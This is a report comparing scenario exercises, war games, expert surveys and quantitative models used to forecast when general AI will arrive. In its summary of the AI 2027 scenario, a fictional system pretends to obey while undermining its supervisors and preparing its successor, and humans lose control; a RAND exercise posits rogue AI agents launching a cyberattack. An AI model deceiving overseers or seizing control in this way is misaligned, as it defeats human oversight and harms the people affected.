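The project team started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent, such as whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations. The team discarded the unsuitable ones, much as the British office had done, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

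The team ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research, which alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It reasoned that governments would not give AI such priority unless progress was exponential. But governments may race because they expect a breakthrough, and no scenario covers the case where they waste money or take risks on one that never comes.

The team also left out worlds in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought such worlds were unlikely. Powerful open models always lead to trouble in these scenarios because of that choice, so the pattern is not a finding.

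The team got comments on the drafts from twenty experts, excluding anyone directly affiliated with the AI industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers argued that the two powers might settle into a long, tense rivalry, so *Arms Race* now has one ending of each kind. The release of strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek's also led the team to add an ending to *Takeoff* in which more countries have capable developers.

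The reviewers included Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who worked on the OECD's scenarios, and two people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. This set is therefore not fully independent of the others either.

The think tank considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. It still lists "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" among its main conclusions. This may well be true, and the think tank points out that even wider use of existing AI would change work and culture. The scenarios themselves are not evidence for it, because the team chose which futures to include.

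### The rules of Intelligence Rising

In a role-playing exercise, players act as governments and companies, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began running informal games of this kind about AI in 2017, and these games became Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what the facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

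In the structured version, four teams play two states and two technology companies, such as the US, China, Google and Baidu. Each turn has three steps:

1. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, such as a new law, a cyberattack or an offer of a treaty.
2. Every team divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries make others possible.
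3. The facilitator reveals and resolves all the choices at once.

The facilitator also keeps scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. These scores affect whether an action succeeds, and the action's results change the scores.

The limit of two actions per turn means teams can't attend to every problem. A government team that uses one action on unemployment and another on a cyberattack has none left for a treaty that turn, even if everyone agrees it is important. Real cabinets face a similar limit, which written plans often overlook.

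Teams also have to commit to their actions before they know what the others are doing, which probably explains some of the tension in the games. Two companies might both prefer to test their systems thoroughly, but one that tests while its rival rushes may lose the market. If neither can see the other's choice, they can rely on a promise to slow down only as far as they trust each other.

### Recurring patterns in 43 games

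Players often reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe and that races made the game world less stable. Companies and governments struggled to align their interests. Cybersecurity was critical to AI development, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. AI capabilities could also advance very suddenly.

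These conclusions come from a structured interview in which a specialist in drawing out expert judgement questioned the game's three senior facilitators. The facilitators had overseen almost 200 hours of play, or about four and a half hours a game, and could compare groups in a way no single player could. But people tend to remember a dramatic betrayal better than an agreement that held, so the interview may have made the games seem more turbulent than they were.

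The facilitators were also not neutral. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, three of the paper's four authors, had developed the early game. Its stated purposes are to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and it deals specifically with a race. A grant from the Long Term Future Fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism supported its early development. Players may leave thinking that races are dangerous, as the designers intended, but the designers had built both the race and the danger into the game.

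The patterns still have some value. The rules put the teams in competition but did not require them to negotiate, so the frequent agreements are more informative than the frequent races. The agreements suggest that people in these roles look for a way out of a race even when the rules reward speed. However, the players knew it was a game, and a real president would also have to persuade a legislature, generals and voters.

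### Exercises that begin with a crisis

RAND, where Delphi originated, runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". Participants are given a crisis at the start and spend about two hours deciding how to respond.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, rogue AI agents have launched a worldwide cyberattack. Players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, work out what the attack means for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise. A separate report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers another scenario, Two Moonshots. Each scenario combines an immediate emergency with a sign that AI may be about to transform the world, so players have to consider both the coming days and the coming years.

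Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is an average of around 13 players per run. The total number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

A short exercise with a fixed crisis can test a particular decision many times. If group after group can't say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the government has found a gap it can close now, whether or not AI agents ever rebel. Girven therefore describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. The format can't show whether the crisis would happen, or how earlier choices might have prevented it, because RAND has already decided both. All the players also belong to the American government, so the facilitators have to imagine how foreign leaders would respond. Intelligence Rising is better for studying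 rivalry, because the opponents are people with their own plans.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, chose a third format. In spring 2025 they held a full-day workshop on several possible paths for AI. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concludes that governments must prepare for all of them, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants read a background paper beforehand and could comment on the draft report, but did not have to endorse it. The report's conclusion is sensible, but the workshop's focus on multiple scenarios made it likely from the start.

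### From the outcome of a game to a probability

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell, which used it before the 1973 oil crisis and came through better than its competitors. Shell benefited from having thought about a crisis without needing to know how likely one was. But this is a single famous success, and companies whose scenarios prepared them for the wrong future have had less reason to publicise their experience.

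Anyone who wants a probability from a game needs information from outside it. The chance that an agreement on AI collapses, for example, is

P(collapse) = P(collapse | race) × P(race) + P(collapse | no race) × P(no race)

Suppose agreements collapse 80% of the time in a race and 20% of the time otherwise. The overall chance of collapse is then 38% if a race has a 30% chance of happening, and 74% if it has a 90% chance. Intelligence Rising always simulates a race, so even a perfectly realistic version could estimate only the 80% figure.

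Role-playing games may help forecast people's decisions, and the 2019 paper on Intelligence Rising cites earlier work on using role-playing for this purpose. A player who has to defend a company's interests against a live opponent may notice an option that an analyst working alone would miss. Role-playing should work best in disputes whose participants, aims and choices are well known, such as a strike or a trade negotiation. In a game about general AI, by contrast, the designers also have to imagine the technology the players are arguing over.

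Repeating the same game does not remove this problem. If the technology tree makes superintelligence arrive too early, it does so in all 43 games, so averaging the results does not correct the error. Organisers can learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could let teams inspect one another's research in half of the games and see whether agreements last longer there, which would also test an argument for inspections under a real treaty.

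If half of all agreements survived without inspections and 80% survived with them, such an experiment would need nearly 40 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total of nearly 80 games is almost twice as many as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising oversaw in four years. RAND's two-hour format makes an experiment of this size more practical, provided that different facilitators run the games and someone who doesn't know which rules applied judges the outcomes.

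## Surveys that ask when general AI will arrive

The most direct way for a government to get a probability that general AI will exist by a given year is to ask well-informed people. Scenarios and games don't provide one. Most surveys have asked each person only once, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month and keeps their answers, so it can later check who was right.

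### Who is on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the institute chose the experts. Staff listed about 4,000 people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, employees of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Of these, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts in all, and the others presumably joined on a colleague's recommendation.

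Of the 339 experts, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Not everyone answers every survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second.

Each survey has five or six questions. An expert who answers all of them for a year earns $2,000, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. Its scoring rewards honest answers. One rule that does this gives a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect the smallest penalty by answering 70%. This incentive is strong for a question about next year but very weak for one about 2050.

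The people who responded differed from those invited. Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about advanced AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups, and the results hardly changed. However, this corrects only for characteristics that the institute recorded. Weighting by profession or age would not reveal, for example, whether economists who find AI exciting were more likely to accept than those who find it dull.

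### The dates in the eighth wave

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year they would expect this to happen, assuming it did. Under LEAP's demanding definition, an AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

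Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the median forecast for the year of agreement is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The overall chance of agreement by a given year this century is therefore 0.8 times the chance conditional on agreement before 2100.

| By the end of | Chance if it happens this century | Rough overall chance |
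|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

By this calculation, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is still below 50%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between the 2050 and 2065 figures.

The calculation is only approximate because the medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts give chances of 95%, 80% and 30% that AGI will arrive this century, and chances of 90%, 30% and 50% that, if it does, it will arrive by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives chances of about 86%, 24% and 15% that AGI will arrive by 2050, with a median of 24%. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

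The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates the full spread of opinion, because it reflects a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement among experts. Across the questions in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variance to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. If the AGI question followed the same pattern, the full spread would be 1/√0.49, or about 1.4, times as wide as the individual one. The middle half of the experts' combined beliefs would then span roughly 37 years instead of 26.

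### What could bring AGI forward or hold it back

The eighth wave also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but Forecasting Research left the answers out of its published highlights. Panellists' reasoning in other waves suggests what they disagree about.

In the fourth wave, in late 2025, some panellists attributed high share prices and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by 2030. This suggests that a shortage of computing power was not the main reason for a forecast as late as 2050.

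Governments could also delay AGI as LEAP defines it, because the system has to be commercially available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expected this later argued that companies' voluntary restraint would make state action unnecessary. Government restrictions or voluntary restraint could keep a system off the market even after it was capable enough to meet LEAP's definition.

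### Rising expectations of AI's impact

LEAP's eighth wave was the first to repeat a question. The question, first asked in summer 2025, was how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

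Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. The share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

These changes are modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The average probability that experts gave to Level 9 or above rose from 32% in the first wave to 35% in spring 2026. The results suggest that experts were becoming more confident that AI would matter about as much as electricity, but only slightly more inclined to expect something larger. They don't show whether experts had changed their dates for AGI, because AI could have as great an impact as electricity without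 reaching AGI.

### Predicting the panel's opinion

LEAP's AGI question is about what panellists will say, and a similar question in the first wave caused confusion. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would say each best matched what had happened. Experts predicted, on average, that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported this as a "23% chance" of a world that most closely resembled that scenario.

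Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. If someone gives rapid progress a probability *r*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose it if it happens and a share *b* if it doesn't, the expected share is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

A panellist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, with *a* at 90% and *b* at 15%, should therefore answer 22.5%. A second panellist who gives it a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct should answer 23%. Their answers are almost identical, although the second thinks rapid progress is more than twice as likely as the first does.

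The institute corrected the paper within weeks. The paper now says that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. That sentence is accurate, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it, and others probably did too, since the three scenarios ran to several pages.

The institute's researchers defended the format on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and a panel's vote provides an agreed way to score the forecasts. They also considered a panel better than a single judge, which the institute had used for the equivalent question in its 2022 forecasting tournament. That question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters put the chance of that by 2030 at about 1%.

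The eighth wave's question avoids the worst of the confusion because it asks for the probability and year of a single event, a majority vote by the panel. The date of 2050 is still a forecast of that vote, which might come several years after AGI first exists because it would take time to show that a system outperforms professionals in every occupation. The vote might also come too early if members judged by a general impression instead of the definition, much as Greg Brockman of OpenAI did when he said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Nobody knows which of these errors would be larger.

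It is also unclear who would vote. The people on the institute's original lists were 40 on average, so many will be about 80 in 2065. A forecaster who takes the question literally has to guess who will replace them and whether LEAP will still exist. Most respondents probably ignored this and gave a date for AGI itself. If so, 2050 is close to a forecast of when AGI will arrive, as readers would assume, but the survey results don't show whether they did. The institute could find out by asking half the panel directly when a system will meet the definition and comparing their dates with the other half's.

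Another dispute, over the fifth wave, shows that forecasters can give an early date without having high expectations of AI. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group because they expected AI to beat them on a forecasting test by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Good Judgment replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of them expected an early win because they thought the test favoured AI. The test has many questions on sport, weather and finance, and developers get repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down such a win, but the comments it quotes from the institute's full report support its point.

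### Two questions, 69 years apart

Before LEAP, most surveys of AI experts drew on people who had published at major conferences. The largest, by the research organisation AI Impacts, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. It asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

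An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Even the survey's organisers were surprised by how much difference the wording made. Perhaps people who read "task" think of something like translating a page, while those who read "occupation" picture a surgeon or a judge and remember everything the job involves. They may also imagine patients and voters objecting, although the question was only about whether machines could do the work.

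The two definitions are nearly equivalent in logic, so this gap mainly shows that researchers had no settled date in mind for a survey to record. The date they gave depended heavily on what the question led them to imagine. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) uses the gap to argue that most disputes about AGI timelines are about definitions, but the gap is weaker evidence for that claim.

LEAP's definition refers to both tasks and occupations, and no one knows how much its date would change if the definition mentioned only one of them. The institute is testing the effects of wording, which were large in one of its earlier surveys. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. Differences this large are possible only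 for very small probabilities, so wording can't have distorted LEAP's 80% to that extent.

### Earlier surveys and newer ones

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had already asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. LEAP's experts gave almost the same median date 13 years later, but for a much harder milestone. Müller and Bostrom had asked only about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person, so LEAP's experts were effectively more optimistic about the technology.

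AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions in 2022 and 2023, so its surveys allow a more direct comparison. The year by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the year for being able to automate every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so a year of visible progress can move researchers' forecasts by more than a decade.

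Old survey answers often circulate as new ones. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* (2025) reported in October 2025 that researchers had released the survey that month, but the respondents had answered it two years earlier, before the first reasoning models came out.

In its March 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked AI researchers how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This doesn't show that AGI is far away, though people often cite it as evidence of that, because the 76% would include a researcher who thinks AGI needs one more good idea and expects someone to have it next year. The meaning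 of "current approaches" has also changed. OpenAI's o1 was only three months old when the survey came out, and some respondents may have regarded large-scale reinforcement learning as something new.

Newer surveys have mostly been about the consequences of AI. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that about 46% of foreign policy experts expected only a few developers to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Brandt and Segal think the first group expects ever larger models to keep winning, while the second expects better methods to make advanced AI cheap. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most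 advanced systems. This is a preference rather than a forecast, but if governments acted on it, the dates in the earlier surveys would be too early.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast an event and update the forecast at any time. It combines the forecasts and ranks users by accuracy. Its forecasts can change within hours of news, while LEAP's stay fixed until the institute asks again.

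The site has two well-known questions on general AI. In February 2026, its users expected a "weakly general" system in February 2028 and a fully general one in July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence*. The Longterm Wiki's figures from early 2026 are a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. The gap of about two years between 2031 and July 2033 may come from differences in the exact question or in when the figures were copied.

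Each Metaculus question lists tests that a single system has to pass. The harder list requires it to assemble a model car using a robot and to pass as human in a long conversation with judges who try to expose it. LEAP's definition has no such physical task, yet Metaculus users expected their system 17 years before LEAP's experts expected theirs. One reason is that passing a short list of tests is easier than doing the work of every office profession, as LEAP's definition requires.

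In 2020, Metaculus users thought AGI was about 50 years away, according to the Longterm Wiki. Their date has since moved nearly 40 years closer. If a forecast takes all the available evidence into account, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly, or that several surprises happened to move the forecast the same way. Forecasters who notice the pattern can correct for it, so it would be a mistake to expect the date to keep moving closer.

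### Why the dates differ by decades

| Group | Asked in | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | 2012–2013 | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | An easier list of tests | February 2028 |
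| Metaculus users | February 2026 | A harder list, including a robot's work | July 2033 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if this century |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if this century |

Differing definitions of general AI account for much of the spread in forecasts, and some forecasts don't define it at all. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with LEAP's detailed conditions and asks how anyone will judge the prediction a year later.

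Survey results also depend on who answers. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, along with framing effects, among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. People who forecast AGI on Metaculus, for example, presumably find the subject important. LEAP reduces this problem by inviting a wider group, but 93% of the people on its lists did not take part.

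Professional background seems to matter little. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Their access to unreleased models is a good reason to take these predictions seriously, but they also need investors and may favour early dates for that reason. It is hard to separate the two explanations using LEAP, because only 20 of its 339 experts worked for the five best-known AI companies.

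Forecasting skill is not a simple guide to when AGI will arrive either. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that an earlier panel of superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and 40% by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters gave it about a 40% chance by 2047, 23 years earlier, though the definitions differ. LEAP's organisers hope that accuracy on short-term questions will show whose long-term forecasts to trust. So far this has not worked well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late did about equally well on questions about 2025.

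When a survey was conducted may now matter more than anything else about it. LEAP's eighth wave closed on 11 May 2026, three days after METR published its result for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, so most panellists had probably answered before it appeared. None of them could have known about the proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October, METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, or the time horizons of about a working week. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than either superforecasters or AI experts had expected.

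Given these results, LEAP's panel would probably give an earlier date if the institute asked again, but it is hard to say how much earlier. The 13-year shift between the AI Impacts surveys shows that researchers can change their minds quickly. However, the autumn's clearest advances were in mathematics and software, so a panellist who chose 2050 because of programming has more reason to revise that date than one who was thinking of psychotherapists or newspaper editors.

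## Models that turn trends into dates

The builders of a quantitative model write down every assumption as a number or an equation, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and see how far the forecast date moves. A survey shows which year an expert chose, but not the reasoning behind it.

The crudest models extend a single trend. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the example of the leading AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But every earlier technology industry that grew quickly eventually levelled off, and revenue is a poor guide to which jobs AI can do.

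The AI Futures Project, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, therefore built a much more detailed model. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, runs it, and Eli Lifland is one of its main forecasters. Their model starts from what AI can already do and calculates when AI could take over AI research.

### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The original model dated it by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which requires a judgment about how long a horizon is enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years of human work at 80% success to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

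A simplified version of the calculation shows what drives the result. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, and METR's 80% horizon for an early version of Mythos was 3.1 hours in May 2026. The horizon therefore has to double *n* = log₂(2,000/3.1), or about 9.3, more times. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the total is

*d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

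months, or simply *d* × *n* if *r* is 1. With *d* at four months, the dates are as follows.

| Length of each doubling | *r* | Months needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter than the last | 0.8 | 17 | October 2027 |
| 10% shorter | 0.9 | 25 | June 2028 |
| The same | 1 | 37 | June 2029 |
| 10% longer | 1.1 | 57 | February 2031 |

Raising *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by more than two and a half years. The threshold matters less, since requiring three years of work instead of one adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months if *r* is 1.

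Doubling times get shorter if AI speeds up the research that improves it. They may also get shorter without this feedback, because the AI Futures Project argues that the curve must eventually bend upwards, since an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. Doubling times get longer if money, chips or skilled staff become scarce.

The full model is just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing the upward-bending curve with a plain exponential one moved his date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing the input that controls the bend could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

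### How faster research feeds back

The full model has 33 inputs. Kwa reduced them to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which makes the feedback easier to follow. The central equations are

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^β

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

Here *R* is research output, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is computing power. *S* is the efficiency of the software, so *C* × *S* is effective compute. The share of research tasks that AI can do, *f*, reaches one half when effective compute equals *E*, and *v* sets how quickly *f* rises.

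The equations form a feedback loop. More efficient software raises *f*, which leaves people fewer tasks to do themselves. They can put more effort into each one, so research output rises and software improves faster. The exponent β counteracts this by making each improvement take more research than the last.

If *f* rises from 50% to 90%, each remaining task gets five times as much human labour. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, research output rises by only 38% (5^0.2), because researchers still need computing power for experiments. Ten times as much computing power, with ζ at 0.7, would raise output fivefold. In this model, automating most research tasks therefore has a limited effect unless computing power keeps growing too.

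Kwa made cautious assumptions, for instance that people will always have to do some tasks and that these delay the rest, but his median date for AI to do 99% of AI research is still 2032. He had to combine slow automation with strongly diminishing returns to push the date past 2036. However, he based the model on educated guesses, wrote it up in about 15 hours, and could not test it on the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

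### From coding to research taste

Programming is only part of AI research. Researchers also choose what to investigate, select experiments and interpret the results, which takes a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. The project's second milestone is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher in taste and makes human AI researchers unnecessary.

After that, the outcome depends on whether better taste produces further improvements faster than ideas become harder to find. In the model behind the project's first forecasts, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. More computing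 power would shorten the 13 years considerably. The project was far from sure of its median, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

Most of the inputs are guesses, so forecasters run the model many times. In each run, a computer draws a value for every input from the range the forecaster considers plausible and calculates when each milestone arrives. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached a milestone. The spread of dates across runs reflects doubt about the inputs but not about the equations, so the forecasters adjust the result by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. His final forecast gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

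### The scenario *AI 2027*

The organisation became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative scenario rather than a model. Published on 3 April 2025, it describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming in 2027 to accelerate AI research. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, AI passes human level around the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The US government notices what AI could do in cyberwarfare and brings the AI companies under closer control without fully nationalising them.

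The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, gradually becomes a corporation of AIs with fewer and fewer human managers. Its system Agent-4 pretends to obey while it undermines its supervisors and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. In the "race" ending, people permanently lose control. The writers finished that version first, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well.

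Government scenarios explore a range of futures, whereas *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy. The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year, though many readers concluded that Kokotajlo and his co-authors were confident about it. If the most likely year has a 15% chance, there is still an 85% chance of a different year. The median in such forecasts is usually later than the mode, because general AI can arrive decades after the most likely year but can't arrive before today. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

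### Later dates, then earlier ones

The table shows how the two men's medians changed. "TED-AI" (top-expert-dominating AI) is AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the AI Futures Project means when it gives dates for AGI. Most of the figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's update of April 2026.

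| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo: automated coder | Kokotajlo: TED-AI | Lifland: automated coder | Lifland: TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2030 (a slightly stronger system) | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the January 2026 forecasts as a long delay, partly because they compared the mode of the old forecast with the medians of the new ones. The medians had also moved later, mostly because the model had changed. With Lifland's inputs, the date for a superhuman coder became about five years later. About two years of that shift came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Including the computing power needed for experiments added another year, as did assuming slower growth in hardware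 and staff. Slower progress on METR's tasks added only about seven months. The old model had also contained a programming error and ignored diminishing returns.

By April 2026, new measurements were leading to earlier forecast dates. METR had revised its tasks, and new models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning at the same rate, but he and his colleagues found no sign of a slowdown.

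In August the team largely stopped relying on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift is *u* today, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and the gain *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the automated coder arrives after

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

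months. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The weak point is *u*. A METR experiment had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4. Using 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to spring 2030, and using 4 moves it to September 2027.

The team also made forecasts from revenue and from the time horizon, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their views, although they had tried not to look at the results first.

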